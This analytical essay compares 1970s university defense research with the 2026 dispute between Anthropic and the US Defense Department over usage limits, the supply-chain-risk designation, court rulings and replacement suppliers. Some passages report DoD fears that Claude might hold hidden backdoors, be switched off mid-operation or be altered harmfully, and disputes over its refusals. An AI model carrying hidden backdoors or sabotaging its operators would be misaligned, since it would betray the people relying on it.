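AI companies published a great deal in the 2010s, including the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They have since become more selective. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and computing power out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. The safety reason is new. Some people worried about AI now think that publishing certain methods would be dangerous, whereas in 1969 the critics of military research wanted more disclosure.

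Openness has therefore survived in part, as something companies can choose. Many still publish papers, and some release model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, often without the training data. Suspicion of secret work has narrowed more. AI researchers have objected to military customers, most visibly when Google staff protested in 2018 against analyzing drone footage for the DoD, but far fewer have objected to commercial secrecy. The Stanford protesters had combined these two objections, since their university's rule limited military contracts by banning secrecy.

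Commercial secrecy can also weaken the protections that remain in universities. In 2002, MIT's industry contracts let a company review a paper for up to about 90 days, mainly to file patents, but MIT would not accept projects in which students needed access to a company's confidential information. Chan and colleagues worried that a project could lose its status as fundamental research if the university accepted tighter restrictions from companies. Export control rules might then apply to work that had been exempt, and a university that had resisted military secrecy for decades could become less open because of a contract with a private company.

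## What is being demanded of AI companies over defense work?

The DoD wants AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, with no extra limits set by the companies. Many AI employees, civil liberties groups and arms campaigners want such limits. AI companies are being pushed in opposite directions, whereas universities in the 1970s were pushed mostly in one direction, because Senator Mansfield and the protesters both wanted them to take less military money.

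The largest dispute so far is between the DoD and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the DoD designated it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from defense systems and contracts. Defense Secretary Hegseth made the designation under two laws. A federal court struck it down under one law in August 2026, but another court upheld it under the second in September, so Anthropic remains shut out of defense work while it seeks a rehearing.

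### The companies' own rules

Google wrote the best-known early rule. In June 2018, after staff protested against its work analyzing drone footage for the DoD, it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

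Google's pledge set much the same limit as MIT's 1969 policy on weapons work. In February 2025, Google removed its list of uses it would refuse. In its new principles, it promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but didn't name any use it would rule out. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

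OpenAI made a similar but smaller change in January 2024. Its usage policy had banned "military and warfare" uses along with weapons development. The new version dropped the general military ban but still prohibited users from developing weapons or harming people. OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA on cybersecurity tools, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

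Anthropic's rules for the DoD allowed more than its later reputation might suggest. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the DoD used a special version, Claude Gov. Its terms permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These terms would not have satisfied someone who thought AI companies should do no military work.

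Anthropic's limits also worked differently from Google's. Google had promised not to take on certain projects, and it could keep that promise without anyone else's agreement. The same general-purpose model can summarize a report or help choose a target, so Anthropic had to limit what its customer did with the model, and the customer had to agree to those limits.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

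In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the DoD began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the DoD's platform for generative AI. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and in July it had won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The DoD told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

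In a January 9, 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required every DoD contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" provision. The requirement appeared in a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's post succeeded the one John Foster held when he argued with Mansfield.

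Amodei defended the surveillance exclusion because he thought AI made things possible that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He defended the autonomous weapons exclusion by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough when a mistake could be so grave. The DoD considered both exclusions unnecessary because law or military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*.

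Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the DoD had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential.

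Amodei answered publicly on February 26. He accepted that the DoD, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the DoD the access it wanted.

### The designation

About an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the DoD and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the DoD to designate the company, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude for its payroll.

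The formal paperwork followed the announcements. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter on March 4. In Michael's account, the risk grew in stages:

- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It asked for an approval role in operational decisions.
- It became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- Its leaders questioned the use of Claude during an active military operation.

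The memo also warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Yet on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth relied on two laws with similar aims but different wording, and the differences explain much of what happened in court. The D.C. Circuit's September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes the newer law.

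| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| What it protects | The DoD's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy, directly or through contractors |
| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
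| Result | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared attacks through the global technology industry. The DoD's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic was an American company with a security clearance, so the government was using both laws in a way that Congress had probably not foreseen.

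### The two court cases

Anthropic filed both challenges on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from carrying out the president's order, Hegseth's contractor ban and the designation under the 2010 law. The injunction restored the situation as it was before February 27 but left the DoD free to switch to other suppliers. The government appealed without asking for an emergency pause of the injunction.

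In Washington, the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against letting courts manage how the DoD obtained AI during a war. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they did agree to hear the case quickly. From then on, the designation under the 2018 law was in force while the other was blocked.

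Lin's final ruling, on August 27, went almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The DoD had accepted the two exclusions for two years while praising Claude, and its records did not mention a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. The February measures came a day after Amodei's statement, and Michael's memo cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason for distrust.

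She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing before it acted and had broken the rules of the 2010 law:

- The secretary must decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The DoD had asserted this, but nothing showed that it had considered any alternative.
- DoD regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written it instead, while he was also negotiating the contract.

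The government's account of the danger had also changed. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that Anthropic might slip something harmful into a future version. Anthropic had shown, without rebuttal, that it can't reach, change or switch off a model once the DoD has installed it, and can't see what the DoD asks it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

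Lin rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his powers, and stressed that the DoD may choose whichever supplier it likes. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal.

In September Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the DoD and its contractors, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The post was legally sound, though it sounded like defiance of Lin's ruling. Under the 2018 law, only the appeals court in Washington can review an exclusion, so Lin could not remove this one.

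On September 25 the appeals court upheld it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product under the law without any bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons did not matter. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, the majority read "manipulate" as skillfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" as simply declining to allow it.

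Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. He rejected the free speech claim because he thought the DoD had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He also thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

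Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the same law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception.

The two courts seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from some of the same incidents. Lin described how Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The question about a military operation arose from a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the DoD that the company had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

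These incidents are weak evidence that Claude would fail in battle. But the majority only had to decide whether the DoD could reasonably worry that it would, and judges usually defer to the military on such questions. Retaliation better explains the sweeping measures of February 27, which went far beyond any security problem the DoD had identified. The majority's account is more plausible for the narrower exclusion from the DoD's own systems, which the DoD could have wanted even if Amodei had kept quiet.

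Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

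Congress wrote the 1969 restriction itself, but it has had a much smaller part in this dispute. In 2026 the DoD set the rule by memorandum. The 2010 law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he sent them six identical letters that didn't discuss any. The committees didn't ask for more information.

### What the designation does and does not prevent

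The surviving designation allows the DoD to refuse to buy from Anthropic and to stop contractors from using Claude in work they do for the DoD. MeriTalk described this effect when the appeals court declined to pause the designation in April. For example, a company that makes radar software for the Navy couldn't build Claude into that software.

The designation doesn't stop the same company from using Claude for its payroll or its civilian products. Hegseth had tried to prohibit that in his post, but Lin found that no law gave him the power. Other federal agencies can also still use Claude under the designation, because Lin blocked them from carrying out the president's order. The designation doesn't require Anthropic to change its terms.

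The practical effects may reach further than the legal limits. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely would be the simplest way for a cautious contractor to avoid a mistake. After the February announcements, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about continuing to work with it.

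Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense-related customers and billions of dollars in 2026. But these estimates cover both the broad ban and the narrower exclusion that survives, and the government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen.

The government has still dealt with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. The National Security Agency had begun using the model, according to news reports at about the same time. The agency is part of the DoD, which was defending in court its judgment that Anthropic's products were too risky to buy.

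### Who should decide?

The DoD's main argument is that a supplier that forbids a legal use of its product is putting its own judgment in place of the elected government's. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide how the country fights and which methods are legal, and no one elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

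Michael said, for example, that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the DoD would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic had meant this as a concession, since it made exceptions possible. But a commander could reasonably object to phoning a software company for permission during an emergency.

A more practical argument concerns reliability. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that, at the July hearing before Lin, government lawyers said AI models were too large and opaque for the DoD to check as it would check hardware. This is a fair point about AI in general,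 but it applies equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors, which the DoD kept buying. The case against Anthropic therefore has to depend on its contract terms or its attitude.

Anthropic replies that it never asked to run military operations. It wanted to decide what it would sell and for what purpose, and it repeatedly offered to help the DoD switch to another supplier. On autonomous weapons, its position resembles that of a manufacturer who says a part isn't safe for a certain load. The people who trained and tested Claude are in a good position to know where it fails.

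The surveillance exclusion is harder to defend on those grounds because it depends mostly on Anthropic's view that the law has fallen behind the technology. That may be right, but Congress normally decides when a law is out of date. Still, one company's refusal doesn't change the law for anyone else.

If law and military policy already ruled out the two uses that Anthropic's terms prohibited, as the DoD argued, then the terms would have restricted the DoD very little, and dropping them would have done little harm. The disagreement makes more sense if both sides expected the meaning of "lawful" to change. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the DoD's own directive, which calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't ban such weapons. The DoD can rewrite that directive whenever it wants, but it could not have changed Anthropic's terms on its own.

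The people who want limits don't all want the same ones. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons that would bind governments as well as suppliers. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology backed Anthropic in the appeals court (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's measures would discourage experts from openly debating the dangers of AI. Many of these groups would probably have preferred stricter terms than Anthropic's, but a ruling against Anthropic would make stricter terms even riskier for a company to propose.

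Lawyers and officials on both sides agree on more than the public argument suggests. Lin said the DoD can choose its suppliers. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government's side, accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of essential AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses". The two sides still dispute whether refusing the DoD's terms can by itself make a company a security risk.

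Henderson wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the DoD considers unreasonable. CCIA similarly complained that the ruling treats open contract terms like hostile sabotage. Software companies routinely restrict how customers use their products, so the concern isn't limited to AI.

The 2018 law has safeguards: the head of an agency must decide in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2010 law has nearly the same requirement, but Lin found that Hegseth had met it with boilerplate. The safeguards will do little if judges accept such statements without checking the reasons for them.

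The DoD lost a similar argument over its 1984 proposal to restrict the publication of unclassified research. MIT, Stanford and Caltech refused those terms together, and the DoD had few other places to get the same research. Anthropic refused alone, and OpenAI made its own deal with the DoD within hours of Anthropic's punishment.

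## What does the 1970s record predict about where military AI work goes?

When one organization refuses military AI work, another will probably take it. That happened with the weapons work MIT and Stanford gave up, and again after Google refused in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026. The 1970s are a poorer guide to how far the DoD can steer the companies that accept its money. In 1969 the DoD provided about 61 percent of MIT's research income, whereas Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the DoD, paid in full, would have come to about 0.15 percent of the company's revenue.

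### Five predictions

| Prediction | Basis in the 1970s | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused work moves to another organization | Draper went on designing missile guidance after leaving MIT, and 25 Stanford staff took $800,000 in contracts to SRI | The DoD cancels the work or goes without it for years |
| Formal tests of relevance or lawfulness change paperwork more than content | DoD agencies disqualified 6.5 percent of projects, and ARPA disqualified none | Someone blocks a use or drops a project because it fails the test |
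| Researchers sort themselves by willingness | Stanford's classified-research staff followed their contracts | People choose employers without regard to defense work |
| The refusing institution loses influence over the work | After 1973 MIT's president could no longer cancel a contract at Draper | The institution that refused still shapes how the DoD does the work |
| The funder keeps the agenda of whoever stays | ARPA gave its AI groups military problems to solve | Companies take the money and build nothing different |

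The amendment and the protests support different predictions. The amendment made the DoD drop projects, and many of them found no other funder because the NSF had little money to spare. The protests led universities to refuse work that the DoD still wanted, and that work moved elsewhere. Today the DoD again wants work that is being refused, so the protests are the closer precedent.

The prediction about researchers has the least evidence, since the best-known move of the period, to Xerox, happened mostly for other reasons. Two recent cases also provide little evidence, because they involve the same customer and partly the same system.

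### Project Maven

The DoD started Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts had far more drone video than they could watch. It wanted software that could pick out vehicles, people and other objects. Google joined later that year as a subcontractor, on work reportedly worth at least $9 million to the company. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter. On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended the following March.

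Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, had reportedly taken over Google's part by the end of 2019. Its software grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines different kinds of intelligence and helps officers choose targets. The Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the system in May 2024, and a year later the DoD raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's income and Palantir's contract limit aren't directly comparable, but Maven clearly continued without Google and became larger than the project Google had left.

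By then Maven, which Google had declined to work on, depended on another AI company, Anthropic. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Palantir had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. Claude was therefore already part of Maven when Anthropic refused the DoD's terms in February 2026.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. Capital Brief reporter McNamee cited a Washington Post account that Maven, which included Claude, suggested and ranked targets in real time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In March, with the war still under way, the DoD made Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier for the whole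 military to adopt, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026).

Nobody can say whether Maven would have developed differently if Google had stayed. Google had said its software was for non-offensive uses, and it might have objected when the system began ranking targets. It might also have dropped the objection, just as it later dropped its list of forbidden uses.

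The 1970s record would not have predicted Google's return to military work. MIT never took Draper back, but Google dropped its ban on weapons work less than seven years after leaving Maven. In July 2025 it signed one of four DoD agreements to develop military AI prototypes, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the others.

### Who took over from Anthropic

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". xAI also agreed to put Grok on classified systems. On May 1 the DoD announced a larger group of companies for classified work. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) named SpaceX (which had bought xAI), OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google. Oracle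 brought the total to eight.

The DoD also shortened the process of admitting a company to its classified networks from about 18 months to less than three.

Signing suppliers was much easier than replacing Claude:

- **March 6:** The DoD's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).
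- **March 17:** The DoD's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic tools in use in Iran. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) carried the remark.
- **June 8:** The DoD was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported.
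- **August 31:** ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.
- **September 10:** Under Secretary Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". His remarks appear in Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

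The 180 days ran out on September 2, so if the DoD finished on Michael's schedule, it missed its own deadline by about four weeks. The work did move, as the 1970s record predicts.

### Did the terms change the work?

The DoD insisted on "any lawful use" and then accepted an agreement that OpenAI described in terms much like Anthropic's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the agreement prohibited mass domestic surveillance and required "human responsibility for the use of force". The Intercept asked how OpenAI could take the contract without running into the same problem as Anthropic. After public criticism, OpenAI and the DoD changed the agreement to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to UDLAP, a Mexican university.

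OpenAI's limits may mostly repeat the law, whereas Anthropic's two exclusions did not depend on it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI deal, as drafted, still allows any use the government considers legal. If so, the revised terms resemble ARPA's relevance statements of 1970, which gave every project a military purpose without ending any of them.

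OpenAI rejects that reading. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders can't check whether these limits have ever stopped anything, because the work is classified and the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment. The little that is public fits the prediction that formal tests mostly change paperwork, but nobody outside has really tested that prediction.

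One important difference from 1970 is that a company can train its model to refuse requests, whereas a relevance statement was only a document. The DoD seems to have understood this. A version of its contract with OpenAI describes special "Mission Models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates", though it is disputed whether that version was a draft or final. On February 6, OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document indicating that they had agreed to the expanded contract with the same version number.

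Both deny agreeing to the phrase. Evans said OpenAI had rejected it in an earlier draft, and a DoD spokesman said it appears in no active contract with the company. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and the Justice Department's lawyer first confirmed that this one was the signed contract. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and eventually said the document was not the final version. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all its text.

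The denials may well be true, since people do sometimes misfile drafts. Even so, someone at the DoD wanted a model that would rarely refuse. That request makes more sense if the DoD expected a model's refusals to limit the department's work more than the contract's wording would.

### What the DoD gets from the companies that stay

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract records through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The government blacked out much of the text, but the records are the best public evidence of what the DoD and the AI companies expect from each other. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the four July 2025 agreements as far more than software sales.

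Under all four, the DoD could give a company test data for military uses and briefings on "operational missions and threats to inform development / release of technologies". The aim was to refine the companies' most advanced models for problems such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Heilmeier did much the same at ARPA when he gave AI researchers military problems to solve.

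The companies also agreed to advise the DoD by commenting on its AI strategy, forecasting the risks of coming models and taking part in tabletop exercises, in which officials and engineers talk through an imagined crisis. Google would brief officials on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on responsible use. Under the February amendment, OpenAI's engineers can work alongside military units, including the combatant commands that run operations.

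Anthropic had signed the same kind of agreement in July 2025, so by refusing it lost a place in these discussions as well as a customer. Whether the public lost much depends on how good the advice is. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own products. She would prefer independent assessments. Her objection is a good one, but the other companies still give the advice, and Anthropic's absence has not made it more independent.

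Anthropic had limited influence over military operations. It was still a supplier when an American strike killed about 120 children at an Iranian school on the first day of the war, yet Amodei told Bloomberg News afterward that he didn't know whether his company's tools had played a part. Anthropic can't see what the DoD asks its models, so by leaving it lost a say over terms and strategy, not over particular strikes.

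Anthropic's influence outside the DoD held up better. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June federal agencies were eager for Anthropic's newest model and for White House guidance on whether they could use it. Critics also contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, and their criticism led OpenAI to revise its terms. MIT had no comparable effect on Draper's later contracts. So the prediction that a refusing institution loses influence holds for the DoD's own work, but less well for the wider argument over terms.

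### Defense money at MIT and Anthropic

Anthropic is the best AI company for this comparison because both its revenue and the size of its DoD agreement are known. The two-year agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate.

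| | Defense money per year | Total per year | Defense share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, all research, fiscal 1969 | $108 million | $176 million | 61% |
| MIT, campus research only | $17 million | about $53 million | about 32% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | up to $100 million | about $67 billion | about 0.15% |

The MIT figures come from Time. The campus total is an estimate that excludes the two special laboratories' share. By this measure, MIT's dependence was about 400 times Anthropic's, or about 200 times without the special laboratories.

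Anthropic's share is based on the most the DoD could have paid. The real share was probably lower, because the DoD had already decided to remove Claude by the third quarter. The figure leaves out Claude sold to the military through other companies, such as Palantir. But even at ten times the agreement's yearly limit, Anthropic's total defense income would have been only about 1.5 percent of its revenue.

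Losing the DoD as a customer has done little visible damage to sales. Anthropic's revenue passed $30 billion, apparently at a yearly rate, in the weeks after the designation, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. Third-quarter revenue was 45 percent higher than the previous quarter's, though Mowshowitz considered that disappointing by the company's standards. In a statement after its refusal, Anthropic offered to keep supplying the DoD "at nominal cost" during the war, with support from its engineers, something no university laboratory in 1970 could have done for long.

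### Where the comparison breaks

In 1969 Congress restricted what the DoD could pay for, and DoD officials, who had to apply the rule to themselves, found nearly all their own work relevant. Today's limits come from suppliers, whose interests differ from the DoD's and who can train their own models to refuse. This weakens the prediction that formal tests change only the paperwork. The prediction still applies to the "any lawful use" clause, because the DoD decides in the first instance what counts as lawful, much as ARPA decided what counted as relevant.

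Companies' reliance on commercial income weakens the prediction about agendas more than the others. ARPA could redirect academic AI because it was the main funder and researchers had few alternatives. Contract records suggest that the DoD can get a special version of a model built, but a customer that provides a fraction of 1 percent of a company's revenue is unlikely to decide what the company researches. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan built around AI that helps to develop better AI, which the company would pursue with or without military customers. The prediction probably still holds for Palantir, which earns much of its income from governments.

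Commercial income also makes it easier for researchers to stay with their employer. When Stanford banned classified research, an engineer on a classified project had to follow the contract elsewhere or change subjects. An engineer at Google who objects to defense work can usually move to another project within the company, and far fewer people resigned over Maven than signed the letter protesting it. If researchers are sorting themselves by willingness to do defense work, much of that sorting may be happening inside companies, where outsiders can't count it.

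Few organizations can build the most capable models, so the DoD would struggle if they all refused to work with it. In principle this weakens the prediction that refused work moves elsewhere, but the leading companies haven't all refused. Bloomberg reported in February that tech workers were urging Amazon and Microsoft to follow Anthropic's example, and both companies signed agreements with the DoD on May 1. To be effective, a joint refusal would also have to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without further consent from the developer. Two of the eight companies, Nvidia and Reflection, work on such models. The DoD could fall back on open-weight models, although the best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading models.

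The government can punish refusal. MIT lost the Navy's missile work when it gave up Draper, but the DoD kept funding Lincoln Laboratory. Anthropic's contract was tiny compared with its revenue, but the government also threatened its commercial business. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that Hegseth's original post, read literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it depends on. A contract's share of revenue doesn't measure this kind of pressure.

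*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing still warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and of customers who might delay purchases or want more contractual protection. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline (Fortune, 2026). The ban may have had nothing to do with the dispute over military terms, and Anthropic has since released newer versions. But investors had reason to notice that a government in conflict with a company could remove its main product from the market overnight.

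Although punishment doesn't weaken the prediction that refused work moves elsewhere, it should make refusals rarer. Companies may accept terms they dislike or avoid proposing limits. Punishment also helps the DoD influence companies that hardly need its money, so commercial income protects a company's agenda less than might be expected from the 0.15 percent.

### Is delay an effect in itself?

A refusal that only moves the work elsewhere may still matter if it makes the work slower or more expensive. Replacing Claude took about seven months, even by Michael's account. Scientific American reported that the military has to remove each connection to Claude separately, and that a replacement must pass strict security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. One expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". Staff also have to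 learn where a new model tends to go wrong.

Opinions differ on whether the replacements are worse. In March a contractor told Reuters that Grok gave inconsistent answers compared with Claude, according to DIGIT. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had an incentive to say so, but the models had also improved since March.

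Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription could match four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, so a version of Claude with the same restrictions might have been no faster.

The best argument for delay is that it gives other people time to act. While the DoD was replacing Claude, a court examined the department's treatment of Anthropic, and OpenAI revised its terms under public pressure. MIT's hesitation over the Trident missile gave its faculty and students time to argue about weapons work, although the Navy gave Draper the project in 1971.

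But the delay didn't restrain the military, which kept using Claude in Iran. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the model to identify targets after Hegseth had ordered the ban. The DoD never had to go without a model, so the burden fell mainly on the staff who had to switch.

The dispute has also made the DoD less vulnerable to the next refusal. Michael called its reliance on a single model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". The DoD now has eight suppliers and a shorter approval process, so it could probably replace any one supplier in much less than seven months.

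## How does the dispute over defense work affect safety culture?

The dispute has probably weakened safety culture at Google, where staff who objected to a military agreement got few answers and no binding limits. The evidence at OpenAI is mixed. Almost nothing is public about the effect inside Anthropic, which refused the DoD's terms. Most of the evidence comes from people who resigned.

### What safety culture means

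The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and developed it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). They defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in an organization and its people, that make safety the overriding priority, so that each problem gets the attention its significance warrants. It has two parts, a framework of rules and procedures that managers are responsible for and the response of staff at every level to that framework. IAEA (2002) added that winning the workforce's commitment matters as much as engineered safeguards and formal systems, and that this takes genuine commitment from the company.

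The 1991 report was meant to help people judge the safety culture of a particular organization, and it includes a section on tangible evidence. In an AI company, comparable evidence would include:

- whether staff raise concerns that could cost the company money
- whether someone with authority answers them
- whether an objection ever changes a decision
- whether people can refuse a task without risking their jobs
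- whether the people who study failures hear about them

A published principle or a signed pledge is weaker evidence, because it costs little until someone has to act on it.

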